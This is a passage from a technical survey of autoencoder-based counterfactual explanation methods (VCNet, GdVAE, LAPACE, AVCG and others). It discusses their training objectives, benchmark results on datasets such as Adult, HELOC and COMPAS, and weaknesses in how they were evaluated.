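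DEAR has a large advantage in validity only for logistic regression, over both methods on Adult and over REVISE on COMPAS. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute this to latent searches getting stuck when the region containing real data ends before the decision boundary. DEAR can push its chosen feature further. If they are right, some of its valid counterfactuals may lie outside that region. The neighbour score would not reveal this, because it measures only the class of the nearest records, not their distance.

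The C-CHVAE baseline also differs from the published method, which is designed to keep features such as sex and race fixed. The baseline changed sex or race at rates of 0.07 to 0.32 on Adult and COMPAS, while DEAR's rate was at most 0.01. Since every feature runs from 0 to 1, switching a binary one adds a full unit to the cost, so part of DEAR's cost advantage over C-CHVAE may come from changing sex and race less often.

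DEAR's indirect changes reflect correlations, and Pawelczyk and colleagues warn against reading its suggestions as causal. Their motivating example is a pay rise, which can come from a promotion or a move to another employer. Time in the job keeps growing after a promotion but restarts from zero after a move, and DEAR's decoder outputs only one value for it.

In the DEAR paper's example from the Adult dataset, the method lowers a 45-year-old's capital loss from 60 to 41. The decoder then raises weekly working hours from 0 to 24 and moves the person into a specialised occupation. It seems implausible that these changes would follow from losing less money on investments.

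## VCNet: the same autoencoder trained with the classifier and after it

Label swapping is simpler than CRUDS or DEAR because it keeps the whole latent code and changes only the class given to the decoder with it. Guyomard and colleagues built VCNet on this idea and tested two versions. In one, the classifier and the autoencoder train together. In the other, the autoencoder learns only from the outputs of an already trained classifier. The design is otherwise the same, so the difference in results gives a rough measure of how much is lost by explaining a classifier using only its outputs.

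### Swapping the label

Let $\hat p$ be the vector of probabilities that the classifier assigns to the classes for a record $x$. VCNet produces a counterfactual in three steps:

1. Encode $x$ together with $\hat p$ to obtain the code $z$.
2. Replace $\hat p$ with a vector $p_c$ in which another class has the highest probability.
3. Decode $z$ together with $p_c$.

With two classes, $p_c$ is 1 for the desired class and 0 for the other. With more than two, VCNet swaps the two largest probabilities, so (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.3, 0.6, 0.1).

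The autoencoder trains without counterfactuals, learning to reconstruct real records of every class, each paired with the classifier's probabilities for it. The decoder therefore learns what real applicants look like when the classifier approves them, which the Mahajan generator's decoder may never do. In the two-class case, however, the decoder trains on fractional probabilities but receives exactly 0 and 1 when it generates a counterfactual. On HELOC, the classifier is right only 71 per cent of the time and probably assigns few probabilities close to 1, so the swap may require the decoder to produce a kind of applicant that was rare in training.

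### Why the code should not contain the class

If the codes of refused applicants occupy a region of their own, the code alone identifies an applicant as refused, and the probabilities add little information for the decoder. Swapping the probabilities then returns almost the same refused applicant. Even if the decoder does use them, training never pairs a refused applicant's code with a high probability of approval, so the decoder's output for that pair is left undetermined. Both problems disappear if the codes of the two classes have the same distribution.

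The CVAE's loss favors a code that leaves out the class. The KL term penalizes information in the code, and the decoder already receives the class as an input, so encoding it again would add to the penalty without improving the reconstruction. Guyomard and colleagues cite models that can change a handwritten digit while keeping the handwriting. In their own test on digits, validity was 0.99, and the counterfactuals often kept the slant of the original, as when a 1 became a 7.

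An incentive is weaker than the adversary in CRUDS, the network that tries to predict the label from the code. *TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026) examines the closely related task of changing an attribute, such as a person's sex, while keeping the record natural. One of its baselines is a CVAE that changes sex instead of the class. Dahal and Kacker argue that the CVAE's code retains the old value and causes needless changes, so they add an adversary for the attribute.

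The results are mixed. On Adult, the adversary reduced the average distance between original and changed records from 3.47 to 2.75. On a set of US census records about public health coverage, the distance rose from 2.34 to 4.52. TabChange used the adversary in six of the eleven cases, and its records were closer to the originals than the CVAE's in four of those six, though by only about 0.1 in two of them. In the other five cases, it flipped only the attribute, because the attribute had little connection with the rest of the record. These distances include reconstruction error. An encoder that has to remove a person's sex from its code may also lose other information about the person, which could explain the worse results. Dahal and Kacker do not report how well a new classifier could predict the attribute from either code, so the claim about retained information is inferred from distances.

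### A test with three classes

Guyomard and colleagues tested the class swap on synthetic data before building it into VCNet. They trained a CVAE on 10,000 points from three normally distributed classes in eight dimensions, then encoded test points from each class and decoded them as members of the other two. In plots of the first two dimensions, the decoded points fell where real members of the requested class do, whichever class they came from.

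These plots suggest that the counterfactuals are plausible, but not that they are close to the original points. A decoder that ignored the code and produced random members of the requested class would give the same plots. Guyomard and colleagues therefore added random shifts to each code, ten per point, and measured how far the decoded result was from the original. If a point's own code gives the closest counterfactual, larger shifts should increase the distance. The distance did increase when the requested class was class 2. From class 0 to class 1, however, it fell as the shifts grew, so the point's own code did not give the closest counterfactual. Guyomard and colleagues suggest this is because the two classes are close together.

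A one-feature example shows how that could matter. Suppose refused applicants earn £30,000 on average and approved applicants £40,000, both with a standard deviation of £5,000. A code free of class information can only record where someone stands within their own class. A refused applicant who earns £35,000 is one standard deviation above their class average, so the swap turns them into an approved applicant who is one standard deviation above the approved average. That applicant earns £45,000, although many approved applicants earn £36,000. The swap adds the same £10,000 to every refused applicant's earnings, including those who only just missed approval.

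If the classes were far apart, no approved applicant would be near and the swap would lose little by comparison. Overlap cannot be the whole explanation, however. If the decoder were linear and shifts in opposite directions were equally likely, the average distance could not fall, because shifts away from the original would add at least as much distance as shifts towards it removed. So either the decoder's response was nonlinear or opposite shifts were not equally likely.

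### Training both together

VCNet has three parts. Shared layers turn the record $x$ into an intermediate vector $h$. A classifier network computes $\hat p$ from $h$. The CVAE's encoder turns $h$ and $\hat p$ into the code $z$, and its decoder reconstructs $x$ from $z$ and $\hat p$. On Adult, the shared layers reduce 29 inputs to 15 numbers, and the encoder reduces these and the prediction to a code of five numbers. Because the classifier uses $h$ as its input, $h$ must contain class information, and only the step from $h$ to $z$ can remove it.

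Training minimises one sum over all records:

$$\sum_i \Big( -\lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(x_i|z_i,\hat p_i)\big] + \lambda_k\, D_{KL}\big(q(z_i|h_i,\hat p_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda_c}{n}\, \ell(\hat p_i, y_i) \Big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $y_i$ the true label and $n$ the number of records. The prior $p(z)$ is the same standard normal for every class.

The relative size of $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_k$ determines how strongly training discourages class information in the code. As listed, the paper's settings for Adult are 0.001 for reconstruction and 1 for the KL term, which would leave almost no information in the code. The appendix probably numbers the weights differently from the formula, because it also lists a "classification" weight for the post-hoc autoencoder, which has no classification loss. If so, the two values are swapped, reconstruction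 has 1,000 times the weight of the KL term, and training only slightly discourages class information.

The baseline for the joint version is the system that *CounterNet* introduced, which also trains a classifier and a generator together but has no variational autoencoder. It minimises three squared errors:

$$(y-\hat y_x)^2, \qquad \big(\hat y_x - (1-\hat y_{x'})\big)^2, \qquad \|x-x'\|^2.$$

The first term of CounterNet's loss rewards accurate predictions, the second rewards a counterfactual with the opposite prediction, and the third rewards a small change. When the counterfactual $x'$ is close to the record $x$, the first two terms conflict, since one pushes the score of a record up and the other pushes the score of a nearly identical record down. CounterNet therefore updates its weights twice per batch, once for accuracy and once for the counterfactuals. VCNet avoids this conflict because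 its loss has no term for counterfactuals.

None of CounterNet's three terms compares $x'$ with real members of the desired class. To test whether this matters, Guyomard and colleagues used a variant of Laugel and colleagues' outlier ratio,

$$\frac{d(x', a_0)}{\text{average distance between two records in } H},$$

where $H$ contains the real records with the same predicted class as $x'$, and $a_0$ is the nearest of them. Lower is better. Averaging over all pairs removes the original ratio's dependence on a single pair of examples.

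VCNet had the better score on all six data sets. The difference was large on Adult (0.04 against 0.31) and Breast Cancer (0.28 against 0.72) but small on Student (0.70 against 0.73). The paper gives no scores for real records, so it is unclear whether 0.70 is poor or normal for a table of 649 students with many categories. But VCNet's counterfactuals were further from the originals on five of the six data sets. On Breast Cancer, the sum of absolute changes was 5.27, compared with 1.51 for CounterNet.

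### The same design from outside

For the post-hoc version, Guyomard and colleagues first train a classifier by itself. They then train a CVAE on the records and the classifier's probabilities for them, giving it its own copy of the layers that it shares with the classifier in the joint version. The two versions have the same predictive accuracy to two decimals on every data set.

The post-hoc version needs no gradients. It queries the classifier once per training record, or at most 32,561 times on Adult, far fewer than the reinforcement-learning generator of Samoilescu and colleagues needed. Guyomard and colleagues note that any model with a probability score would work, although they tested only neural networks. For two classes, a service that returns only labels would probably suffice, because the vector $p_c$ consists of a 0 and a 1 anyway.

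The table compares the two versions. The last two columns give the number of epochs (passes through the training data) for the training that included the autoencoder.

| Data set | Validity: joint | Post-hoc | Plausibility score: joint | Post-hoc | Epochs: joint | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 250 | 10 |
| OULAD | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 40 | 40 |
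| HELOC | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 200 | 100 |
| Student | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 50 | 50 |
| Titanic | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 1.21 | 100 | 20 |
| Breast Cancer | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 100 | 30 |

Validity fell on every dataset, by between 16 and 54 percentage points. The post-hoc version's plausibility was nearly unchanged on Adult, OULAD and Student, but much worse on Titanic and Breast Cancer and somewhat worse on HELOC. Its score of 1.21 on Titanic means that the average counterfactual was further from its nearest real passenger than two random passengers in the same class are from each other.

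Shorter training may account for much of the lost plausibility. OULAD and Student, the two data sets on which both versions had the same number of epochs, show almost no loss. Adult had only 10 epochs, but it is so large that the network still received roughly 2,000 updates, compared with about 500 on Titanic. The drop in validity is harder to explain this way, because validity on Student fell from 0.96 to 0.46 with the same number of epochs.

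The plausibility score can also be high when counterfactuals fail. $H$ depends on the class that the classifier assigns to the counterfactual, so a failed one counts as plausible if it resembles an ordinary refused applicant. On Student, more than half of the post-hoc counterfactuals failed, so the score of 0.75 mostly describes records that do not have the requested class.

Nor did the post-hoc version trade validity for much smaller changes. Its counterfactuals were slightly closer to the originals on four data sets, by 9 per cent at most, and on Breast Cancer they were 46 per cent further away. (The paper's text counts only three data sets with smaller changes, and its list does not match its own table.)

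### What the drop in validity measures

Guyomard and colleagues conclude that joint training aligns the explanations better with the predictions. That is a reasonable reading of the table, but the post-hoc version makes a single pass and never runs the result through the classifier. With query access, it could check each counterfactual and try again if it failed.

A search like C-CHVAE's can make a large difference to validity. In *CounterNet*'s tests, C-CHVAE reached full validity on Student and Titanic, where post-hoc VCNet reached 0.46 and 0.38. Its changes were larger than post-hoc VCNet's, with an average total of 22.5 compared with 19.7 on Student, and 22.2 compared with 15.6 on Titanic. On Breast Cancer its validity was hardly better than post-hoc VCNet's, so a search does not always help. The two papers trained their classifiers separately, so this comparison is approximate.

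The form of search that needs the least compute would be to draw several codes from the encoder's distribution for the same applicant and decode each one. If each draw on Student had an independent 46 per cent chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 95 per cent of the time. But the draws are probably far from independent, and another figure from the same experiment suggests that many failures were not close to succeeding.

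That figure is the prediction gain, which Guyomard and colleagues define as the rise, from original to counterfactual, in the classifier's probability for the class it assigns to the counterfactual. For a failed counterfactual, this is the original class. The post-hoc version's average gain on Student was 0.41. No gain can exceed 1, so the 46 per cent that succeeded contributed at most 0.46 to that average. The failures must then have averaged at least $(0.41-0.46)/0.54$, or about −0.09, which means that, on average, the classifier was almost as confident in the original decision after a failed swap as before it.

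The decoder may have largely ignored the swapped probabilities because the code already revealed the class, which would explain this result. Trying a few nearby codes would not correct that, but a search as wide as C-CHVAE's might. This explanation is untested because the paper does not measure how much class information either version's codes contain.

Joint training also changes the classifier. The reconstruction loss adjusts the shared layers, so the classifier relies on features that also help to rebuild the record. Two classifiers with an accuracy of 0.90 can disagree about many students, and one that shares its layers with a decoder may be more likely to give decoded records the desired prediction. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the jointly trained classifier is easier to explain. The comparison is best read as measuring the disadvantage of making one unchecked attempt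 from outside the classifier, which is probably greater than the disadvantage of outside access alone.

### Later versions and tests

*Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) independently evaluated VCNet on explaining why a detector had classified network traffic records as attacks. VCNet was the fastest method compared, and its validity was 0.97 in one of the tests. But on the UNSW-NB15 traffic data set, it lagged behind in sparsity, changing too many features. Label swapping has no term that favours few changes, and every feature passes through the decoder. VCNet also returns only one counterfactual per record, so a network analyst who cannot act on it has no alternative.

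The original design has no means of keeping age or sex fixed either. Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues (2026) add one in ImmutableVCNet, an extension presented in *Generating Efficiently Realistic Counterfactual Explanations*. They also run ablation studies, removing or replacing parts of VCNet to find out what each contributes, and compare ImmutableVCNet with VCNet and a range of other methods. They report significant benefits for realism. Like VCNet, ImmutableVCNet aims to avoid the limits of post-hoc explanation, so it cannot be used to explain a classifier already in use.

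### GdVAE: a counterfactual from a formula

Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, take the opposite approach to class information. They also train a CVAE and a classifier together, for images, but their classifier works directly on the code, so the code has to contain the class.

Each class has its own normal distribution of codes. Applying Bayes' theorem to these distributions gives a classifier with no further parameters. The encoder takes the class as an input, but the class of a new image is unknown, so the model starts from the overall class frequencies and alternates between sampling codes and updating the class probabilities.

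Let $\mu_c$ be the average code of the desired class, $\mu_k$ that of the current class, and $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix that both share. The log-odds of the desired class are then a linear function of the code:

$$f(z) = w^\top z + b, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_c - \mu_k).$$

A user who wants the classifier to assign the desired class a probability $p$ needs a code with $f(z') = \delta$, where $\delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The nearest such code lies straight along $w$:

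$$z' = z + \frac{\delta - f(z)}{w^\top w}\, w.$$

Suppose $w = (2, 1)$, $b = 0$ and the original code is $(-1, 0)$. Then $f(z) = -2$, which gives a probability of 0.12. A target probability of 0.8 corresponds to $\delta = 1.39$, so the step is $(3.39/5)w = 0.68w$, and the new code is $(0.35, 0.68)$, calculated without a search. Haselhoff and colleagues also derive a version that measures distance relative to the spread of the codes. It replaces the direction $w$ with $\Sigma w$, which equals $\mu_c - \mu_k$, so every counterfactual moves parallel to the line between the two class averages.

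The formula is exact only for codes, but the user receives a decoded image, which the classifier encodes to a slightly different code. Haselhoff and colleagues add a loss that penalises this difference. They then request probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95 and compare them with the classifier's output. With the spread-based distance, the typical (root mean square) error is about 0.09 for handwritten digits and 0.19 for smiles in celebrity photographs, so a request for 0.8 on a smile could easily produce 0.6.

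Haselhoff and colleagues adapted several post-hoc methods to explain the same GdVAE classifier. This removes one weakness of the VCNet comparison, where the two versions explained different classifiers. One of the methods, ECINN, estimates the direction of change from data instead of calculating it from the classifier. On the smile task, the correlation between requested and actual probabilities was 0.72 for ECINN and 0.82 for the formula, but ECINN's result varied so much between training runs that the difference may be due to chance.

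EBPE, which trains a separate encoder and decoder for the finished classifier, reached 0.94. A post-hoc generator that trains on the classifier's responses can therefore match the requested decision more closely than a built-in formula, which is another reason to doubt that outside access alone explains post-hoc VCNet's low validity. However, EBPE's images were much less realistic, with a Fréchet inception distance (a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones as a group) of 192, compared with 86 for the formula.

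The formula also requires the classifier to be linear in the code. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, GdVAE classified 65.1 per cent correctly, compared with 69.0 per cent for a jointly trained CVAE with an unrestricted classifier. To use the formula, a bank would have to replace its existing model with a GdVAE and accept any such loss of accuracy.

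## LAPACE: paths to typical members of the desired class

GdVAE gives each class its own normal distribution of codes, but a bank must replace its existing classifier to use it. *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar latent space for a classifier already in use. Each class has several clusters of codes. The paper's algorithm, LAPACE (Latent Path Counterfactual Explanations), draws a straight line from the applicant's code to the centre of each cluster in the desired class and decodes points along the line. LAPACE needs only the labels the classifier returns.

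The main aim of LAPACE is robustness to both model changes and input changes. A counterfactual is robust to model changes if it stays valid after the bank retrains its classifier. A method is robust to input changes if it gives nearly identical applicants nearly identical suggestions. Jiang and colleagues argue that advice without these properties probably reflects arbitrary behaviour of the model or the algorithm.

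### Clusters reserved for each class

The autoencoder, L-GMVAE (label-conditional Gaussian mixture VAE), has a mixture of normal distributions as its prior, as C-CHVAE does. The difference is that every component belongs to one class. Let $C_y$ be the set of components reserved for class $y$. The model first picks a component $s$ from this set, then draws a code and decodes it:

$$p(s|y) = \frac{1}{|C_y|} \ \text{ for } s \in C_y, \qquad p(z|s) = \mathcal{N}(\mu_s, \sigma_s^2), \qquad x \sim p(x|z).$$

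With five components per class, an approved record comes from each "approved" component with probability 1/5 and never from a "refused" one. The decoder receives only the code, so the class can affect the record only through the code's position. In VCNet, by contrast, the code should leave out the class, which the decoder receives separately.

The encoder has one network that estimates the component, $q(s|x,y)$, and another that estimates the code, $q(z|x,s,y)$. Training maximises a bound with the same three parts as C-CHVAE's:

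$$\begin{aligned}\log p(x|y) \ge\; & \mathbb{E}_{q(s,z|x,y)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(s|x,y)}\Big[D_{KL}\big(q(z|x,s,y)\,\|\,p(z|s)\big)\Big] \\ & - D_{KL}\big(q(s|x,y)\,\|\,p(s|y)\big).\end{aligned}$$

The second term keeps a record's code near the centre of its component. In C-CHVAE's prior every component has variance 1, whereas here training adjusts both the centre $\mu_s$ and the spread $\sigma_s$. For one coordinate, with encoder mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty is

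$$\ln\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_s)^2}{2\sigma_s^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

For a given set of codes, this penalty is smallest when $\mu_s$ is the average of the codes assigned to the component, so the centre should represent a typical member. But an average can fall in a gap between codes. If three applicants have codes 1, 2 and 6, the centre is at 3, where there is no applicant. The penalty also pulls the codes towards the centre, which makes gaps less likely, but in the experiments both divergence terms had weights of at most 0.5, compared with 1 for reconstruction.

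Jiang and colleagues credit the last term with making the model use all its clusters, but it can do so only indirectly. As in C-CHVAE, the term is largest when the encoder assigns an applicant to one cluster with certainty, whether the other applicants go to the same cluster or to different ones. The term therefore rewards uncertain assignments, which at least give every cluster some share of the data.

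L-GMVAE trains on the classifier's own predictions, so the bank's system has to label each training record once.

The method passes categorical features through a sigmoid, which gives each category a number between 0 and 1, and then rounds each number separately. If a feature had three categories with outputs of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, all three would round to 0 and the record would have no category. This probably did not happen in the experiments. The 13 features of the Adult data, seven of them categorical, took up only 13 inputs, so each categorical feature apparently had just two values. The method has not been tested on a feature such as occupation with a dozen categories.

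### From the applicant's code to each centre

Once L-GMVAE is trained, LAPACE needs no search:

1. Encode the applicant's record, together with the predicted class, to obtain $z_x$.
2. For each centre $\mu_s$ of the desired class, compute $(1-\tau)\,z_x + \tau\mu_s$ for a series of values of $\tau$ from 0 to 1.
3. Decode every code into a record.
4. Ask the classifier which of these records get the desired decision.

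Suppose the applicant's code is $(-2, 0)$ and one of the centres is $(2, 2)$. In steps of 0.25, the path passes through $(-1, 0.5)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1.5)$ before it reaches the centre. If the classifier refuses the first two records on the path and approves the other three, the decision changes at $(0, 1)$.

Jiang and colleagues evaluate three points on each path. LAPACE-First is the first point that receives the desired decision, here the one decoded from $(0, 1)$. LAPACE-Last is the decoded centre. LAPACE-Middle is decoded from $(1, 1.5)$, halfway between the codes of the other two. An applicant can choose between a small change and a larger one that leads further into the approved class. Five paths with 21 points each require 105 queries in total, about a hundredth of what C-CHVAE needs to search ten shells.

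In an example with handwritten digits, LAPACE turned a 5 into a 7 along three paths, each ending in a different style of 7. The decision was likely to change from about $\tau = 0.7$ onward. Some of the images in between resemble a 9 or a 3, as a straight line between two classes can cross the region of a third class or a region with no data.

Other methods also interpolate in a latent space, including the one in *Counterfactual explanations via latent space projection and interpolation*. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* that such paths can produce unnatural records if they ignore the decoder, because the latent space is usually very simple and the decoder contains most of the complexity of the data. L-GMVAE may be particularly prone to this problem because its clusters can move apart during training. The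 decoder would then have been trained on few codes between a refused cluster and an approved one, where LAPACE-First may well lie.

A path also starts from a reconstruction of the applicant's record, which can differ from the original. For an applicant just short of approval, the reconstruction alone may change the decision. LAPACE-First would then be the reconstruction at $\tau = 0$, and its differences from the original record would be reconstruction errors.

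### Results on four data sets

Jiang and colleagues used HELOC, Adult, COMPAS and a wine quality data set. On each data set they trained a random forest and a neural network, with accuracies between 73 and 82 per cent. They then trained a separate L-GMVAE for each classifier, with five clusters per class. They generated counterfactuals for 100 test records that the classifier had put in class 0, and repeated this five times with different records.

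They compared LAPACE with five methods:

- NNCE returns the nearest training record with the desired prediction.
- FACE also chooses real records and favours those in well-populated regions.
- RobXCE looks for counterfactuals that survive changes to the classifier.
- DiCE generates a varied set of counterfactuals.
- DRCE, from *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) by Leofante and Potyka, aims at robustness to input changes. In theory its guarantee can require an infinite number of counterfactuals, so in practice it selects a small, diverse set of training records.

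None of these methods generates records with an autoencoder. The post-hoc version of VCNet would have been a natural comparison, since it also trains on the classifier's predictions and needs no gradients. Because the experiments include neither it nor C-CHVAE, they cannot show that reserved clusters improve on other latent spaces.

All methods except DiCE always found valid counterfactuals. LAPACE had the best local outlier factor (LOF) for every data set and classifier. NNCE and DRCE consistently produced the counterfactuals closest to the original records. LAPACE-First was comparable, while LAPACE-Last required changes about as large as RobXCE's. The closeness score averages over all the counterfactuals that a method returns for an applicant, so LAPACE's score includes the paths to distant centres, which the applicant could ignore. LAPACE's suggestions were more diverse than those of DiCE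 and DRCE on Adult and COMPAS, but less diverse on HELOC and Wine, which have only numerical features. Only NNCE was faster than LAPACE.

LAPACE scored better on LOF than methods that return real people's records because its counterfactuals are more typical of the approved class, not more realistic. The approved applicant nearest to someone who was refused tends to be at the edge of that class, where records are sparser, while LAPACE moves towards the middle.

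Another test in the paper was less favourable to the autoencoder. Jiang and colleagues drew a synthetic data set from each L-GMVAE, trained a new random forest on it, and measured the forest's accuracy on real records. They compared this accuracy with that of a random forest trained on real data. If the synthetic records captured everything relevant, the two accuracies would be about equal.

| Data set | Numerical + categorical features | Explained classifier | Trained on real data | Trained on synthetic data |
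|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 23 + 0 | forest | 74.0% | 71.1% |
| HELOC | 23 + 0 | neural | 91.8% | 90.0% |
| Wine | 11 + 0 | forest | 89.7% | 87.4% |
| Wine | 11 + 0 | neural | 85.9% | 84.2% |
| Adult | 6 + 7 | forest | 93.8% | 81.1% |
| Adult | 6 + 7 | neural | 88.8% | 75.9% |
| COMPAS | 3 + 4 | forest | 90.8% | 85.0% |
| COMPAS | 3 + 4 | neural | 92.3% | 84.0% |

These figures apparently measure agreement with the explained classifier, not with the true outcomes. On Adult, the explained forest itself predicts true incomes with an accuracy of only 81 per cent, so a new forest would hardly reach 94. (The low figures for HELOC's forest are out of line with the others and may be an exception.)

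The loss is at most 3 percentage points on the numerical data sets, 6 to 8 on COMPAS and 13 on Adult. About three quarters of the people in the full Adult data set have low incomes. If Jiang and colleagues kept that balance, a classifier that always predicted "low income" might do nearly as well as the forests trained on synthetic data.

An autoencoder can fail this test and still get an excellent LOF, because the test draws on the whole distribution of records, while the LOF was measured only on LAPACE's counterfactuals, many of which are near a centre. For Adult, L-GMVAE seems to have found sensible typical records without learning much about how people vary around them. LAPACE-First's results on Adult are therefore less trustworthy than LAPACE-Last's, which depend only on the typical records.

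### The same five records for everyone

LAPACE-Last gives every refused applicant the same five records, the decoded centres of the approved class, so it is perfectly robust to input changes. Jiang and colleagues measured robustness by adding slight noise to each record ten times, generating new counterfactuals and calculating how far they were from the first ones. For LAPACE-Last this distance must be zero, as it would be for any program that returned the same approved applicant regardless of input.

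The score therefore doesn't separate useful stability from a failure to adapt to the individual. Two applicants with nearly the same finances should get nearly the same advice, but LAPACE-Last also gives the same five records to a student and a retired surgeon. A fuller test would also measure how much the advice differs between very different people. LAPACE-First adapts to the applicant but doesn't guarantee the same stability, because a slight change in the input can move the first approved point one step along the path.

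Validity has a similar explanation, because every path ends at a centre. If the classifier assigns that centre to the desired class, the path contains at least one valid record for any applicant. Jiang and colleagues found that all the centres had the desired class for all eight classifiers. This guaranteed full validity for LAPACE-First and LAPACE-Last, so testing 500 records per classifier added no evidence. The result for LAPACE-Middle is informative, because a record between two valid ones could have been invalid.

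The check is necessary because training does not guarantee that the decoded centres will pass it. The loss contains no term for the classifier's decision on a decoded centre, and Jiang and colleagues warn that a low loss is not enough. The check takes very little computation, since a bank only has to submit the five centres to its classifier and drop any that it rejects. Post-hoc VCNet has no comparable safeguard.

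Robustness to model changes is more of an empirical finding. Jiang and colleagues retrained each classifier 20 times on different selections of the data and tested the old counterfactuals on the new versions. The share that stayed valid rose steadily from LAPACE-First to LAPACE-Middle to LAPACE-Last, whose counterfactuals remained valid every time. This agrees with Pawelczyk and colleagues' results on switching between equally accurate models.

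The perfect score is based on less evidence than the number of test records suggests, because for each data set and classifier it comes from testing the same five records under 20 new models. Those models were also trained on selections of the same data. The experiment does not cover the changes to a classifier that occur when a bank tightens its lending policy or retrains after a recession. The bank could at least resubmit the five centres after each update to check which still lead to approval.

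Jiang and colleagues also count privacy as an advantage of LAPACE, because it returns synthetic records, while NNCE, RobXCE and DRCE can reveal a real customer's record. This argument is reasonable for a large cluster, but the centre of a cluster with only a few unusual people could still closely resemble one of them, and the paper includes no test for this.

### Limits set by the user

The centre of a cluster has its own age, sex and credit history, and LAPACE's basic algorithm does not preserve the applicant's. C-CHVAE copies immutable features from the original record. LAPACE instead lets the user set limits and corrects the path wherever a decoded record breaks them.

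The user writes each limit as a differentiable function $g$ that is at most zero when the record satisfies it. For an income of no more than £50,000, $g(x)$ is income minus 50, in thousands. If a record on the path breaks the limit, LAPACE adjusts its code by gradient descent,

$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\,\nabla_z\, g\big(\mathrm{Dec}(z)\big),$$

and repeats this until the record satisfies the limit or a maximum number of corrections is reached. Here $\mathrm{Dec}$ is the decoder and $\eta$ the step size. The derivative passes through $g$ and the decoder, both of which belong to the person producing the explanation. The classifier does not appear in it, so the method still needs only query access and works for a random forest.

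Suppose the decoded income is 54, and that it rises by 3 for each unit of the code's first coordinate and by 1 for each unit of the second, so the gradient is $(3, 1)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, one correction changes the code by $(-0.3, -0.1)$ and lowers the income by $3 \times 0.3 + 1 \times 0.1 = 1$. Four corrections bring it to 50. Changing the code also lets the decoder adjust debt and savings to suit the lower income, whereas overwriting the income would leave them unchanged.

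Jiang and colleagues suggest handling several limits at once by adding their functions. Taken literally, this can hide a violation. If one function equals 4 and another equals −6, the sum is −2 and the record passes although it breaks the first limit. Replacing negative values with zero before adding would solve this. Their digit example, which removes the dash from a 7 by penalising only the pixels above a threshold, seems to work this way.

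Jiang and colleagues tested these corrections only on HELOC and Wine. They wrote 18 limits for HELOC and 10 for Wine. Each limit sets a range for one feature or requires one feature to exceed another. REVISE's contradictory bills broke a limit of the second type. For each test record, they picked five limits at random and counted a success if at least one valid counterfactual on the path satisfied all five. They compared LAPACE with two versions of FACE that also produce a path, one by interpolating and the other by moving from one real record to the next.

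| Data set | Classifier | FACE, interpolation | FACE, real records | LAPACE, values overwritten | LAPACE, gradient correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | forest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HELOC | neural | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wine | forest | 0.74 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wine | neural | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gradient correction succeeded every time, but so did overwriting the offending values. The correction would be better only if it made the other features fit the new values more closely, and Jiang and colleagues report no plausibility scores for the constrained counterfactuals. The result does show that when a path leads into the middle of a class, far from the decision boundary, five of the record's values can be changed without moving it out of the class.

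Neither data set has categorical features, which make the correction harder. Rounding a category to 0 or 1 gives a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient would have to come from the values before rounding. Rounding could then undo the correction. The test also didn't require any feature to stay exactly the same, as age or sex would have to.

Personal limits also weaken the guarantee of stability. If a limit depends on the applicant's own record, such as a rule that age must not fall below its current value, the corrected end point differs from person to person.

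### AVCG: one generator for many classifiers

LAPACE becomes robust to model changes by heading for the middle of a class. Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin (2026), in *AVCG*, make robustness part of the training objective. Their Amortized Variational Counterfactual Generator produces a counterfactual in one pass, like the Mahajan generator, but trains against a whole distribution of classifiers. Let $\theta$ stand for a classifier's weights, $P(\theta)$ for the distribution over them, and $x'$ for the counterfactual that the generator makes from the record $x$, the desired class $y'$ and a code $z$. Training minimises

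$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,y')}\,\mathbb{E}_{P(\theta)}\big[\log p_\theta(y'|x')\big] + D_{KL}\big(q(z|x,y')\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,y')}\big[d(x',x)\big].$$

The first two terms come from a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability of the desired class, averaged over codes and classifiers. Jensen's inequality gives this bound by moving the logarithm inside both averages, so the objective favours counterfactuals on which the classifiers agree. If two classifiers both give the desired class a probability of 0.745, the average logarithm is −0.29. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.50, the average probability is the same but the average logarithm is −0.35.

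The bound concerns the classifiers' decisions and not the data, so any realism has to arise indirectly, as in the Mahajan generator.

Duell and colleagues obtain their distribution from a single neural network by using dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units. Each selection of units, or mask, gives a slightly different classifier. One version of the generator, AVCG-B, draws new masks throughout training to approximate Bayesian uncertainty about the weights. The other, AVCG-R, uses a fixed set of masks whose validation loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best. This approximates the Rashomon set, the collection of models that fit the data almost equally well.

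Both versions have to run the bank's network with parts of it switched off and differentiate the result, so ordinary gradient access isn't enough, and neither version works on a random forest.

The larger of the two tolerances in the main tables, $\epsilon = 0.8$, is also very loose for two-class data. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, a model that gives every record a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so the tolerance would admit classifiers no better than random guessing.

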